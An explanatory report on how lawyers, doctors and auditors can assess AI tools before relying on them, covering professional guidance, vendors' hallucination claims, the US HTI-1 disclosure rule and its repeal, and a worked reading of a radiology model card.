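# What lawyers, doctors and auditors can verify about an AI tool before relying on it

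## What must a lawyer, doctor or auditor know about an AI tool before relying on it?

Lawyers, doctors and auditors are licensed and personally responsible for the advice, diagnoses or audit opinions they give. AI tools now do a growing part of the work behind those judgments. A vendor (the company that sells or licenses the tool) supplies it to the professional or, more often, to their employer, and usually neither the professional nor the employer helped build it. All three professions allow this, but under their rules members should learn something about a tool before relying on it. How much they should learn, and who in a firm or hospital should do it, varies widely.

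A lawyer typically uses AI for legal research. They type in a question, such as whether a landlord may keep a deposit after a flood, and get back a few paragraphs of analysis with case citations. A hospital doctor may use software that reads a patient's pulse, blood pressure and lab results as they enter the record, and alerts staff when the pattern resembles early sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. In a clinic, the more familiar tool is the AI scribe, which listens to the consultation and drafts the note. In its release *AI and smarter systems help doctors reclaim time for patients*, the General Medical Council, which regulates UK doctors, said that more than a quarter of them reported recent improvements that helped them give good care, and that AI was among the improvements they cited most.

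Auditors use AI to screen journal entries, the postings that make up a company's ledger. Managers who falsify accounts often do it through such entries, and a large company makes far more of them than an audit team could read. So a tool scores every entry for oddities, such as a weekend posting or two accounts that rarely appear together, and the auditor investigates the entries with the highest scores. Newer tools also draft audit documents or carry out several steps of a task on their own. The accountancy body ACCA says in *AI-related risks in audit* that the spread of these generative and "agentic" tools across audits is accelerating.

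### How the tools go wrong

A language model writes by predicting likely text, which may be false. A hallucination is content that the system invents or falsely attributes to a source. For example, a legal research tool might cite a case that no court decided, or an AI-written clinical note might describe an examination that the doctor never performed. Hallucinations are hard to spot because they read like everything else the tool writes.

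Many vendors of research tools try to reduce the problem with retrieval-augmented generation (RAG). The system first searches a collection of documents, such as a database of judgments, and the model then writes its answer from the passages found. The lawyer can read the cited judgment. But the search may return an overruled case or miss the leading one, and the model may cite a real judgment for a statement the judgment does not support. This second error, called a misgrounded citation, is harder to catch than an invented case because a lawyer who only looks up the case name will find that the case exists. Sepsis alerts and ledger screens usually run on models that classify patients or ledger entries instead of writing prose, so their errors are false alarms and misses.

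The buyer cannot settle any of this by inspecting the model. Vendors commonly treat the model, its training data and its built-in instructions as trade secrets, and a vendor may rent the underlying model from another company that shares little about it. Even full access would not help much, because a large model consists of billions of numbers set by training, and no one can yet reliably tell from them why the model gave a particular answer. Any explanation the tool gives for its answer is also generated output and can contain the same errors.

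People are poor at catching an AI tool's errors because of automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output and to miss or discount evidence against it. When the software raises no alarm, a doctor may find a worrying blood pressure less worrying than they would have without the software.

### Tool validation and output checking

A professional who cannot inspect an AI tool's inner workings can still test the tool or check its answers. Tool validation means testing how well a tool performs on a defined task before using it. Output checking means examining a single answer, note or result before acting on it.

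People use "verifying the AI" to mean both testing a tool and checking a particular output, so the difference is easy to miss. Suppose a clinic's trial shows that an AI scribe gets a drug dose wrong in one note out of two hundred. The clinic can use that figure to decide whether to buy the tool, but a doctor still has to read each note to find out whether it contains an error. Reading one note gives the doctor very little evidence about whether tomorrow's notes will be correct.

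Checking a tool's output also doesn't reveal what the tool missed, a problem that matters most to auditors. Suppose a screening tool scores 400,000 journal entries and flags 250. The auditor can investigate all 250, but for the other 399,750 must rely on evidence that the tool seldom misses entries it should flag. Doctors and lawyers face the same problem when a sepsis alert fails to sound or a search omits the leading case. Someone can look for misses by redoing at least a sample of the work without the tool, but otherwise the professional depends on the tool's validation.

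Validating a tool takes effort up front, and checking its output takes effort every time. A profession that lets its members check less when a tool has been well validated therefore makes AI much more useful to them. The rules differ on whether to allow this.

### Lawyers

In July 2024 the American Bar Association (ABA), the national lawyers' organisation in the United States, issued Formal Opinion 512 on generative AI. The opinion is advisory, but it interprets the ABA's Model Rules of Professional Conduct, on which states base their own binding rules. Under the opinion, a competent lawyer must have a "reasonable understanding" of the capabilities and limitations of the specific tool they use, not just of chatbots in general. Lawyers need not become experts in the technology. They can acquire this understanding themselves or draw on someone else's expertise, and they must keep it current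 as the tools change.

The ABA gives more specific guidance on confidentiality than on accuracy. It says a lawyer should read a tool's terms of use and privacy policy, or consult someone who has read them, to learn who can see what the lawyer types into it. It does not tell lawyers to find out the tool's measured error rate.

Under the opinion, a lawyer who relies on a tool's output without "an appropriate degree of independent verification or review" may breach the duty of competence. The appropriate degree depends on the tool and the task. The ABA gives the example of a lawyer who uses AI to summarise a large set of long contracts. If the lawyer has already tested the tool on a smaller subset, read those contracts in full and found the summaries accurate, they may not need to read all the rest. Validating the tool beforehand therefore replaces some of the checking of its output. The ABA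 gives no figure for the size of the subset or the accuracy required.

The opinion also allows less verification when the tool is designed specifically for legal practice or the task is a discrete one such as generating ideas, particularly if the lawyer's past experience with the tool gives a reasonable basis for trusting it. This is the least convincing part of the opinion, because a vendor's decision to build for lawyers is weak evidence of accuracy, and a lawyer who seldom checks a tool's output will remember only the errors that happened to surface. The ABA still bars lawyers from relying on a tool alone to advise a client or negotiate a claim, whatever its record.

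California's bar first proposed a stricter rule, which its drafting committee narrowed after public comment. Under the first draft of new comments to the state's conduct rules, a lawyer "must independently review, verify, and exercise professional judgment regarding any output" used in representing a client, according to LawNext's *California Bar Proposes Rule Requiring Lawyers to Verify Every AI Output* (2026). Read literally, that would have required the contract lawyer to check every summary, however well the tool had done in the trial. The revised version, in the State Bar of California's *Proposed Amendments to the Rules of Professional Conduct Related to Artificial Intelligence* (2026), calls for professional judgment over every aspect of the use, including inputs, and keeps an unconditional duty to verify cited legal authorities. Before filing with a court, a lawyer would have to make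 sure that no authority is fabricated, misstated or taken out of context. This covers misgrounded citations as well as invented ones.

That seems the better place for a flat rule, because anyone with a legal database can look up a citation in minutes, and false citations are the failure for which courts have sanctioned lawyers. Reading the case takes somewhat longer. The second comment period ran to August 2026. California's legislature has meanwhile passed its own bill on attorneys and AI. In mid-September the bill was still awaiting the governor's signature or veto, according to *California Leads the Way With New Slate of AI Bills* (Tobey, Carr and Atleson, 2026). The New York State Bar Association's *Legal Ethics Guidelines for Lawyers’ Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), approved on October 31, have separate guidelines for using AI tools competently and for verifying AI-assisted work.

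### Doctors

The Australian Health Practitioner Regulation Agency (Ahpra) gives the clearest account among medical regulators of what practitioners should read about an AI tool. *Meeting your professional obligations when using Artificial Intelligence in healthcare* tells them to review, at a minimum, the tool's product information. That should cover how the vendor trained the tool, which populations it tested the tool on, the intended use, the limitations, and the clinical settings in which nobody should use it. Ahpra also wants the user or their organisation to test every tool for fitness before clinical use. Practitioners must still apply their own judgment when Australia's medical device regulator, the Therapeutic Goods Administration (TGA), has approved a tool. The TGA usually does not regulate AI scribes, because their makers intend them for general purposes, so a clinic's own trial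 may be the only test of a scribe that anyone other than the vendor has run. Whether or not there has been a trial, the practitioner must check that the scribe's notes are accurate.

New Zealand asks for less. The Medical Council of New Zealand's *Guidance on using artificial intelligence (AI) in patient care* (2026) requires doctors to be satisfied that a tool is safe and suitable for the patient, but for this they need only a "general understanding" of its purpose and its main capabilities and limitations. They should also know whether the digital tools they use involve AI, which can be hard to tell when a vendor has built it into a device or an inbox. The council asks them to check output "as far as is reasonably practicable", acknowledging, as the Australian guidance does not, that a busy doctor cannot check everything.

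American guidance sets the highest standard for what a professional should know about an AI tool. The Federation of State Medical Boards (FSMB) represents the boards that license and discipline US doctors, and its policy advises those boards but does not bind them. The FSMB's *Navigating the Responsible and Ethical Incorporation of Artificial Intelligence into Clinical Practice* (2024) says physicians should know enough about a tool's design, training data and outputs to assess its reliability and spot bias. They should be ready to give a rationale for following the tool's recommendation, and should document their reasons if they depart from it. Following it with no rationale may fall below the standard of care (the level of skill and caution that the law and the boards expect), even if the patient does well.

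The federation recognized that some models are too complex for anyone to follow, and did not want boards to forbid them. It expects the physician to offer "a reasonable interpretation" of how such a tool reached its output, and to explain why following or ignoring that output met the standard of care. The physician can justify the decision from the patient's signs and the medical evidence. But without access to the model, and probably even with it, the physician can offer only a plausible story about which inputs drove the result. A confident story could do harm if a patient or a board took it for knowledge. The federation may revise the policy. In May 2026 it set up a workgroup to draft recommendations or model guidelines for the boards, with particular attention to tools that work with little or no physician supervision (*Federation of State Medical Boards Announces New Workgroup*, 2026).

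In the UK, the GMC's *Artificial intelligence and innovative technologies* says that doctors are responsible for the decisions they take with AI and must work within the limits of their competence. They should also discuss a technology's uncertainties and limitations with patients, which they can hardly do without learning what these are. So UK doctors also have some duty to find out about a tool, but they have to infer it, since the regulator doesn't prescribe any reading.

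### Accountants and auditors

Accountants have an international code, which the International Ethics Standards Board for Accountants (IESBA) writes and many national bodies adopt or adapt. Its provisions on technology took effect in December 2024. They apply to any technology, AI included. An accountant in public practice, which includes an auditor, who intends to use the output of technology must determine whether that use is appropriate for the intended purpose. The code lists factors to consider:

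- the nature of the activity the technology will perform
- how far the accountant expects to use or rely on the output
- whether the accountant can understand, use and explain the technology, or has access to an expert who can
- whether someone has appropriately tested and evaluated it for the purpose intended
- prior experience with it, and whether its use for that purpose is generally accepted
- the firm's oversight of its design, operation, monitoring and updating
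- controls over who may use it and how
- whether the inputs are appropriate, including the data and the decisions people make while using it

This list is the fullest of the three professions' and the only one that names both testing for the specific purpose and the firm's controls. But the code only requires the accountant to consider these factors. It doesn't specify how much testing is appropriate, or what happens if the accountant doesn't know the answer on one of the factors.

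Five accountancy institutes in the UK and Ireland have proposed more pointed advice through their joint committee, the CCAB. Its *Draft statement to the accountancy profession* (2026), which went out for consultation in June, tells accountants never to take AI output at face value, to verify it against authoritative sources, and to press vendors for model cards, which are short standard documents that state a tool's purpose, data, measured performance and limits. (The committee's ethics group wrote an initial draft, had several AI tools write new versions, partly to provoke discussion, and refined a composite of the results.) Checking against an authoritative source works well for a tax rate or a quoted accounting standard. It helps much less with ledger screening, because no source lists which entries are suspicious and the auditor has to investigate.

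In July, the international board, IESBA (2026), announced staff guidance on emerging technologies, with a publication on AI to come next. According to *Technology does not break the Code. But it does test it* (Chartered Accountants Worldwide), the board scheduled the AI publication for the fourth quarter of 2026 and planned no further changes to the code itself for now. In a June presentation, IESBA (2026) acknowledged that its own technology experts had warned that adoption is outpacing understanding in the profession.

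### The individual or the firm

In all three professions, the person who acts on an AI tool's output is accountable for doing so, even if an employer approved the tool. The rules differ on what that person must know about the tool itself.

Lawyers are personally responsible for having that knowledge, but they may rely on other people's expertise to get it. A partner in a large firm can use a technology team's assessment, while a sole practitioner has the same duty but no in-house team to consult. Opinion 512 also requires a firm's managers to establish clear policies on the use of generative AI, and California's proposed comments would require them to make reasonable efforts to do so.

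Medical regulators are more explicit about who is responsible for what. The GMC holds whoever creates, tests or updates a technology responsible for that work, whether they are developers, employers or doctors, and holds the treating doctor responsible for the clinical decision. The Medical Council of New Zealand says doctors must take reasonable steps to establish that a system is safe and suitable if their employer, institution or professional body has not approved or endorsed it. Australia's updated accreditation standards for general practices now include AI criteria, and suggest that practices audit the outcomes of AI recommendations for missed or mistaken diagnoses, as Healthed reported in *New mandatory criteria for AI use laid out in updated accreditation standards*. The FSMB expects more knowledge from the individual physician than the other regulators do, and in the same document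 recommends that the hospitals and insurers who select tools give physicians training and performance reports. A physician whose hospital doesn't follow that recommendation would struggle to meet the expectation.

Accountancy rules come closest to recognising this difficulty. The individual accountant decides whether to rely on a tool, but the firm holds much of the information needed for that decision. Audit quality-management standards separately make the firm responsible for the technology its teams use. The IESBA code therefore directs accountants to consider whether their position in the firm allows them to obtain the information, which a junior auditor's position often will not.

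In practice, the organisation tends to validate the tool and the individual to check its output, using the organisation's results to judge how carefully to check. The organisation in turn depends on the vendor for information. State medical boards do not regulate tools, the GMC does not approve them, and bar associations and accountancy bodies write rules for their members. An accountant can ask a vendor for a model card, as the CCAB advises, but the accountant's code of ethics does not oblige the vendor to provide one.

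## What do vendors disclose, and which of their claims can a reader check?

Vendors usually state in their documents what a tool is for and who should use it, but they give much less useful information about how often it gets things wrong. They may give no error rate, or one from their own test on data the buyer cannot see. A reader with no technical training can still check some claims at a desk, and can often tell from the wording which claims nobody outside the company could check.

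### What LexisNexis promised

The legal publisher LexisNexis announced its AI research assistant, Lexis+ AI, in autumn 2023 and advertised "linked hallucination-free legal citations". It explained the phrase the following spring in *How Lexis+ AI Delivers Hallucination-Free Linked Legal Citations*, by Serena Wellen, its vice president of product management. Wellen acknowledged that no generative AI tool is 100% accurate, but wrote that Lexis+ AI, unlike other vendors' tools, delivers "100% hallucination-free linked legal citations connected to source documents".

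This promise covers only "linked" citations. Jeff Pfeifer, the company's chief product officer for the US and several other countries, told Legal Dive that "linked" means a user can review the reference through a hyperlink. In a later post, LexisNexis (2025) described its citation service as a barrier that keeps the software from linking to unverified citations. If the barrier works, a linked citation leads to a real document almost by definition. The model could still invent a case elsewhere in the same answer without breaking the promise, because that case would appear without a link. Wellen told users to check any unlinked citation and called such citations rare, but gave no figure.

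A working link also doesn't rule out a misgrounded citation. In its 2025 post, LexisNexis warned that AI answers may misstate or misquote real cases. It said that invented citations, the error its "100%" claim covered, are often the easiest to detect. It also told lawyers to vet every linked citation thoroughly before using it.

The promise also doesn't cover outdated or missing authority. LexisNexis has since added an "At Risk" warning, which appears on a case when a court has overruled a point of law that the case took from another decision. The warning should help a lawyer avoid weak precedents, but not find relevant cases that the tool left out.

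A lawyer can click the links to test the narrow promise that every linked case exists. A single link to a nonexistent case would disprove it, but confirming that the cases exist would show very little about whether the tool's answers were right.

Buyers can check some of Wellen's other claims more easily than others. Anyone who subscribes to both Lexis+ AI and its competitor Westlaw Precision AI could test the claim that Lexis+ AI answers twice as fast. The claim that it saves users "up to 11 hours per week" is based on what customers in a commercial preview told the company, and it gives only the top of the range. Wellen also wrote that every question passes through at least five checkpoints, but buyers can't verify this because the checkpoints run inside the vendor's system.

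Researchers at Stanford University tested Lexis+ AI and its competitors in 2024 and found that they still hallucinated. Pfeifer, of LexisNexis, replied that the company's own analysis suggested a much lower rate. A reader can't compare the two rates without knowing what each side counted as a hallucination. In *Hallucination-Free?*, the published version of the Stanford study, Magesh (2025) complained that vendors often left the word undefined in their marketing and offered no empirical evidence for their claims. A company that counts only invented cases will report a lower rate than a researcher who also counts citations to real cases that don't support the claim, even for the same answers.

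### How legal vendors changed their claims

LLRX's *Tracking hallucination marketing claims from legal tech vendors* compares archived copies of vendors' web pages with the current ones. LexisNexis has replaced "Hallucination-Free" with "Trustworthy" in the title of Wellen's post and deleted the opening paragraph that repeated the original slogan. The old wording remains in the page's web address and in the Australian version of the post. In the British version, *How Lexis+ AI Delivers Linked Legal Citations*, LexisNexis promises only that all results have linked citations.

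Other vendors also weakened their claims. Casetext said its legal assistant, CoCounsel, "does not make up facts". Thomson Reuters bought Casetext in 2023 and later marketed CoCounsel as reducing or minimising hallucinations, while telling users to verify everything. Until mid-2024, vLex said its tool's data source ensured that it referred only to real cases. It then adopted the slogan "trust but verify". Some vendors were careful from the start. The author found little sign that the legal AI company Harvey had ever promised hallucination-free output, and Harvey published a benchmark on hallucinations in October 2024. The author had expected to find that vendors generally once claimed perfection, but concluded that the main ones had been somewhat more cautious, though most had overclaimed.

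The newer claims are more honest but harder to check. A single invented case disproves "does not make up facts", but "minimises hallucinations" is compatible with almost any result, because the vendor hasn't said how many hallucinations remain or what it is comparing the tool with. A buyer could only check such a claim if the vendor also gave a hallucination rate, its definition of the term, the kind of question tested and the version of the tool.

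Vendors may also be more cautious in written marketing than when their salespeople talk to law firms. LLRX's comparison covers only web pages, but it opens with a lawyer who had filed AI-written pleadings containing errors. The lawyer blamed training sessions in which the vendor, Eve, gave assurances about its safeguards. Another litigant defended errors in a filing by quoting LexisNexis's promise, but the attorney was still fined $3,500. In mid-2025 LexisNexis added a notice to its blog that views in "externally authored materials" might not reflect its own. The notice appeared on a post by one of the company's vice presidents, which LLRX's author found strange. Since pages and disclaimers change, a firm that relies on a vendor's claim should save a dated copy and ask the vendor to repeat the claim in the contract.

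### What a federal rule required of hospital software

American hospitals have had more reliable information to read than marketing. The Office of the National Coordinator for Health Information Technology (ONC), part of the US health department, runs a voluntary certification programme for electronic health record software. Nearly all hospitals have certified software because they need it to take part in some Medicare programmes. ASTP/ONC (2025), as the office was then known, cited a 2021 survey in which 96% of hospitals and 78% of physicians reported having a certified record system.

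Since January 2025, a rule called HTI-1 has required developers of certified software to disclose 31 "source attributes" for each predictive tool, such as a sepsis alert, that they supply as part of the software. ONC's guide to the requirement, *Decision support interventions* (2024), lists all 31. Developers may mark 11 of them as unavailable.

| Subject | What the developer must describe | May it be marked unavailable? |
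|---|---|---|
| Developer and output (4 items) | Name and contact details; who funded the technical work; what value the tool produces; whether that is a prediction, a recommendation or something else | No |
| Purpose (4) | Intended use; intended patients; intended users; whether the tool informs, augments or replaces a clinical decision | No |
| Cautions (2) | Tasks, situations or populations to avoid; known risks and limitations | No |
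| Training data (4) | Rules for including and excluding data; use of variables such as race, sex and date of birth; how well the data represent those groups; relevance to the setting where staff will use the tool | No |
| Fairness in development (2) | Approach to making output fair; approach to reducing bias | No |
| External validation (4) | Where the test took place; who ran it; whom the data represent; how it worked | Yes, all four |
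| Measured performance (5) | Validity and fairness on data from the same source as the training data; validity and fairness on outside data; studies of effects on patients | Yes, except the two results on same-source data |
| Monitoring (4) | How and how often the developer monitors validity and fairness; validity and fairness on local data | Yes, for the two local results |
| Updates (2) | How and how often the developer updates the tool; how often it corrects performance problems | Yes, both |

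Validity is how well a tool's output matches what is true of the patient or what later happens. A developer has to report validity on data from the same source as the training data, where a model usually does best. The developer may mark as unavailable the information a hospital would most want, which is how the tool performs at other hospitals and at the buyer's own, and whether patients do any better because of it. If external validation is marked unavailable for a sepsis alert, for example, a purchasing committee learns that nobody is known to have tested the tool outside the data its maker started with.

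The rule sets no minimum performance and doesn't specify which measure of validity to report, so two developers can comply with figures that nobody could compare. It also has no item for an underlying model rented from another company. Developers must also analyse and reduce each tool's risks, including risks to safety, reliability and privacy. When a hospital adds another vendor's tool, the record software must let staff enter the attributes, but the rule doesn't require that vendor to provide them.

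Most clinicians may never have seen this information, because the software only has to show it to "a limited set of identified users". Those users can easily check the stated purpose and population against their own hospital, but they have to trust the developer's account of the training data and of its efforts to address bias.

### Reading a model card field by field

The Coalition for Health AI (CHAI), whose model-card working group included people from hospitals and technology companies, turned the HTI-1 list into a standard form. The draft it published for comment in November 2024 (CHAI, 2024) includes a completed example for Aidoc's BriefCase-Triage. The software looks for bleeding inside the skull on head CT scans and alerts staff so that a radiologist can read a suspicious scan sooner. An Aidoc employee sat on the working group, so the vendor understood the form. CHAI did not endorse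 the product and said it was still reviewing the example.

The top of the card gives the tool's name, developer, contact details, release date, version and regulatory status. A buyer can check nearly all of this. Aidoc describes version 2, released in May 2022 and cleared by the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), and links to the FDA's public document on the device. The version matters most, because test results for one version may not hold for the next. Before relying on any figure further down the card, the hospital should check that it is being offered the version Aidoc tested.

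The next field covers uses and directions. Aidoc limits the tool to adults and to head CT scans taken without contrast dye, and tells radiologists that they must still read the full images. A children's hospital could rule the tool out from this field alone. The form also covers uses to avoid, but there Aidoc largely repeats that the tool is only for triage and only for trained specialists. It doesn't name any type of scan or patient on which the software does badly.

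The warnings are the weakest part of the card. Aidoc describes the risks mainly as lost time. A false alarm takes up a radiologist's time, and a missed bleed may too. That makes sense if radiologists read every scan with the same care and speed. Aidoc doesn't discuss automation bias, although it does mention that radiologists who are used to the software could lose time if it becomes unavailable. It rates the clinical risk as low but doesn't explain how it applied the international framework that CHAI's instructions refer vendors to for that rating.

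Aidoc entered "None" under "known biases or ethical considerations", but further down it reports that it had no data on the race of the patients in its test. Aidoc may well know of no bias, but it couldn't have checked for racial bias in that study. This is partly a problem with the form. In its instructions for this field, CHAI repeats its instructions on out-of-scope uses and never asks the vendor which biases it tested for.

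A section called "trust ingredients" covers the type of model, its data, bias, maintenance and security. Aidoc says it developed and validated the model on more than 10,000 scans, mostly from 2021 and 2022, taken at varied hospitals. It keeps the names of those hospitals and the exact size of its training sets confidential, so a buyer can't check how closely the hospitals resemble its own. Aidoc also says a team monitors performance around the clock, but it gives no results. The security certificates it lists concern how the company protects information, so they don't help a radiologist judge accuracy.

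This section also has a field for the name and version of any foundation model, a general-purpose model on which the vendor built the tool. Aidoc built its own model, so the field doesn't apply. For an AI scribe, it could be the most useful line on the card, because it would show the clinic which company's model writes the notes. The clinic could then read what that company has published about the model and ask the vendor whether it retests the scribe whenever the model changes.

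A short set of entries on transparency covers who funded the technical work, which third parties supplied parts of the tool and whom the developer consulted. Aidoc says that it funded the work itself and consulted physicians, health system administrators and patient groups. It doesn't name any of them, though CHAI asks for names where possible in its instructions.

### What the numbers on the card show

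The card's key metrics fall under usefulness, fairness and safety. For each, the vendor states a goal, a result, an interpretation, the type of test and the data behind it. CHAI distinguishes internal tests, on patients from the same population as the training data, from external tests, on a different population. It also has terms for local tests, on data from the same healthcare system or institution, and prospective tests, done before the tool enters real-world use. Aidoc describes its own study as blinded, retrospective (using existing scans) and multicentre (from several sites), but doesn't say which of CHAI's categories applies.

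Aidoc tested the software on 220 cases from five US sites. It reports a sensitivity of 96.15%, meaning the tool flagged 100 of the 104 cases with a bleed, and a specificity of 94.83%, meaning it correctly did not flag 110 of the 116 cases without one. The 95% confidence interval for sensitivity runs from 90.44% to 98.94%, so the results are consistent with a true miss rate of nearly one in ten.

A radiologist would also want to know the positive predictive value, the share of a tool's alarms that are correct. Aidoc names this as a secondary measure but gives no figure on the card. In the test, 100 of 106 alarms were correct, or 94%. Nearly half of the test cases had a bleed, so the share would be lower in a hospital where bleeds are rarer.

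Suppose only 50 of every 1,000 scans at a hospital show bleeding. With the same sensitivity and specificity, the software would flag about 48 of those 50 scans and about 49 of the other 950, so only about half of its alarms would be correct. A department could do this calculation before buying if it knew how often its own scans show bleeding.

Aidoc found no statistically significant difference in performance by age, gender or location. But the tool made only ten errors in the whole test, too few to rule out a real difference between groups.

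Under safety, Aidoc reports that its software took 33.5 seconds on average to send an alert, compared with 267.6 seconds for an earlier device. It measured this only on bleeds the software correctly flagged, so the result excludes missed ones. Aidoc interprets the figures as a time saving over the standard of care, although it compared the software with another device. The test didn't measure whether faster alerts helped patients, though they may well do so.

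In the last part of the card, which lists further evidence, Aidoc enters "N/A" for clinical trials and links to its own collection of more than 100 publications and conference abstracts. A buyer can look these up but should also search for studies independently, since a vendor has little reason to collect unfavourable ones.

### The AMA's guide

The American Medical Association (AMA), which represents US physicians, has written a guide for doctors reading a card like this. The *AI Tool Evaluation Guide* (2025), last updated in February 2026, requires no deep technical expertise. It covers five subjects: the clinical use and user, the relevance of the data, the risks, the measured performance, and how the tool fits into daily work and who monitors it. For each subject, it lists basic facts to establish, warning signs and follow-up questions. The doctor decides what level of risk is acceptable.

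The warning signs are the most useful part, because a doctor can spot them without knowing any statistics. They include:

- a vague intended user, such as "for clinicians in the ambulatory setting"
- the word "validated" with no explanation of how
- a claim of no notable biases without results for subgroups of patients
- one headline figure, such as accuracy, without the trade-off between missed cases and false alarms
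- results only from past records, with no test in real practice
- no account of how the vendor will tell clinicians about updates

Aidoc's card does well on some of these, naming the users and reporting both sensitivity and specificity. It does worse on others, because its results come from past records, no race data supports its claim of no known biases, and Aidoc says it submits retrained versions to the FDA but doesn't say how it tells customers about them. The AMA says such signs call for further questions but may not disqualify a product. The AMA also uses the same Aidoc software as its example of an FDA-cleared device, and tells physicians that clearance doesn't always involve clinical testing.

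Many of the AMA's questions depend on the specialty. It says a dermatologist should ask whether a skin cancer tool works on the scalp, hands and mucous membranes, and a neurologist should ask whether a stroke tool's training data included patients seen some time after the stroke as well as emergencies. In emergency triage, the AMA accepts that doctors may tolerate more false alarms to miss fewer cases. For generative tools, it suggests asking when fabricated information is more likely.

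The guide also includes a question about what the vendor treated as the correct answer when it scored the tool. This might be a biopsy, a laboratory test or the opinion of a panel of experts. This matters because a tool that agrees with a panel 95% of the time will share the panel's mistakes. Aidoc says on its card that reviewers identified the true bleeds, but not how many reviewers there were or how they settled disagreements. The card links to the FDA document for the methods.

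Doctors can answer some of the AMA's questions from the card and what they know about their own patients. They depend on the vendor to answer others, and a vague answer to a specific question is itself some evidence.

### The end of the US requirement

The duty to provide the 31 attributes ends on December 28, 2026. In late December 2025 the office proposed a rule, HTI-5, that would have removed 34 of the certification programme's 60 criteria, revised seven more and dropped the model card requirement. Vaidya (2026) reports in *ONC cuts health IT certification criteria in HTI-5 final rule* that the final rule, released in October 2026, removes only 14 criteria. The final rule still drops the model card requirement. According to Pennic (2026), in *ONC Finalizes HTI-5 Deregulatory Rule to Cut $1.55B in Health IT Compliance*, it also ends developers' duties to manage the risks of their predictive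 tools and to keep the information up to date. The US Government Accountability Office's review, *Department of Health and Human Services*, confirms the effective date.

In the proposal, quoted by Healthcare Dive, the office said it had "no publicly available evidence" that the requirement had improved patient care. It had hoped, for example, that hospitals would remove deficient algorithms or test a tool on local data. This is a fair reason to doubt that disclosure makes patients safer, but the requirement had been in force for less than a year, and a hospital that rejects a tool after reading its card has no particular reason to announce it. HTI-1 had also let developers mark their results on local data as unavailable.

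Nonalgorithmic's *Who is exposed when the label comes off?* (2026), a commentary on the change, lists further reasons the office had by the time of the final rule: clinicians rarely opened the cards during care, compliance costs discouraged investment, and the safety of algorithms was a matter for the FDA and for the federal rule against discrimination. ONC's *Health Data, Technology, and Interoperability* (2026), the text of the rule, argues that lighter requirements will bring more competition and so give health providers more choice. The health department expects the whole rule, not just the end of model cards, to save $1.55 billion.

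Most of the public comments opposed removing the cards. Some commenters pointed out that the main readers were always the hospital teams that buy tools and oversee their safety, not clinicians at the bedside. That seems right, and it weakens the office's argument that low use justifies removing the cards. A committee might read a card once before a purchase and again when something goes wrong, and both readings could matter a great deal. The office also relies on the FDA, whose device review doesn't cover many of the decision-support tools inside health records.

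### Getting the information by contract

Hospitals can still ask for everything on the HTI-1 list. Nonalgorithmic recommends writing the 31 attributes into the purchase agreement and requiring them again with every model update. It also advises hospitals to monitor the tools themselves and to keep records of the alerts and outputs that staff override. A large hospital system can probably insist on such terms. A small practice buying a standard subscription has much less bargaining power, so such practices gained most from a requirement that covered every customer.

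A contract can also go further than HTI-1 did. Nonalgorithmic gives the example of WISeR, a Medicare pilot in six states that uses AI to help decide whether to approve treatments in advance. The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, obtained records of the pilot through a lawsuit. In Texas, the AI approved 62% of requests. Human clinical review raised the figure to 84%, so reviewers approved more than half of the requests that the AI had not. The vendors earn part of their pay from savings on denials.

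Nonalgorithmic suggests that model cards were meant to reveal this kind of fact. But HTI-1 called for vendors to disclose only who had funded a tool's technical development, not whether the vendor earned more when the tool's answer was no or how often people overturned its output. A hospital that wants this information should ask for it separately.

HTI-1 never applied to the tools that lawyers and auditors use, but much of its list would be relevant to them. It could help accountants decide what to ask for when they follow the CCAB's advice to press vendors for model cards. A law firm could ask which kinds of legal question the vendor tested, who graded the answers, whether misgrounded citations counted as errors, and which version of the tool was tested. An audit firm could ask whose ledgers the vendor used, how many known false entries they contained, and how many of those the tool missed.

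## Do professionals read and understand this documentation?

Documentation about an AI tool helps professionals only if they receive it, read it and make better decisions because of it. Clinicians tell researchers that they want this information but often have no time to read it. When researchers have tested clinicians on the most important statistics, the majority answered incorrectly. There is little evidence that reading a model card improves anyone's decisions.

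### Getting the document to the user

HTI-1 required developers to describe the source attributes in plain language but let them show the description on the screen, behind further clicks or through a link, according to HIMSS's *HTI-1 Final Rule Fact Sheet* (2024). A doctor responding to a sepsis alert might therefore see only the alert. ONC's *DSI Benefits for Clinicians* (2024) told clinicians to say "show me the source attributes!" to their leadership and the developer of their record system, but a clinician who had never heard of source attributes was unlikely to ask.

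Hospitals that buy the tools have also had trouble getting information. In August 2022 California's attorney general began asking hospitals how they address racial and ethnic disparities in the decision tools they buy. The California Department of Justice (2026) wrote, in a letter opposing the end of the model card requirement, that many hospitals said they relied on the vendor's own assessment that a tool was ethical and unbiased. Hospitals generally had little insight into how vendors had built their models. The inquiry began more than two years before the requirement took effect, so it is stronger evidence that hospitals needed the information than that they later used it.

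Some hospitals now get model cards through voluntary schemes. The letter reports that CHAI introduced its cards at 36 health systems in 2025. In Europe, *Requirements and key factors for the successful implementation of AI*, an interview study, says that model cards are not yet widely used and that clinicians lack the training, time and manufacturer information to check tools themselves.

### Whether anyone opens it

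When ONC proposed dropping the requirement, it argued that "most clinical users lack the time or technical background" to engage with the attributes, and said there was no public evidence that any doctor, nurse or administrator had opened one. The California Department of Justice, which quotes both statements, replied that providers had told its investigators that clear information from vendors was important. It also cited a CHAI survey in which about 90% of more than 150 respondents rated AI transparency as important.

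Neither side provided a count of how often staff open the attributes. ONC relied on the absence of published evidence. California cited a survey showing that people value transparency, but respondents can easily say they do, particularly if they belong to a coalition that promotes model cards. If record systems log when staff open the attributes, their developers could provide the count.

Interviews suggest that lack of time is a large part of the problem. *Understanding Clinicians' Informational Needs for AI-Driven Clinical Decision Support Systems* (Mingels et al., 2026) reports interviews with eight clinicians and eight AI experts in the Netherlands. The clinicians often described themselves as intrigued by AI, but many said they or their coworkers wouldn't have time to read up on a model. They also expected users to skip or forget disclaimers. The eight clinicians were probably keener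 than most of their colleagues. The researchers had invited 26, and eight of those who declined said they had no time for the interview.

In *Interactive Model Cards*, Crisan and colleagues (2022) report a similar doubt from interviews about standard cards. One interviewee said that some people read documentation only when they run into a problem, and wondered how many would read through a card in advance while on the job. Another thought the cards looked more like the summary of an academic paper than a general introduction to the model.

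### What clinicians want to know

Mingels and colleagues showed participants one prediction model described in three formats: a model card, a "Model Facts" label and TRIPOD-AI. The Model Facts label is a one-page format that Sendak, Gao and colleagues designed to tell front-line clinicians when and when not to use a model's output (*Presenting machine learning model information to clinical end users*, 2020). TRIPOD-AI is a checklist that researchers follow when they report prediction models in journals.

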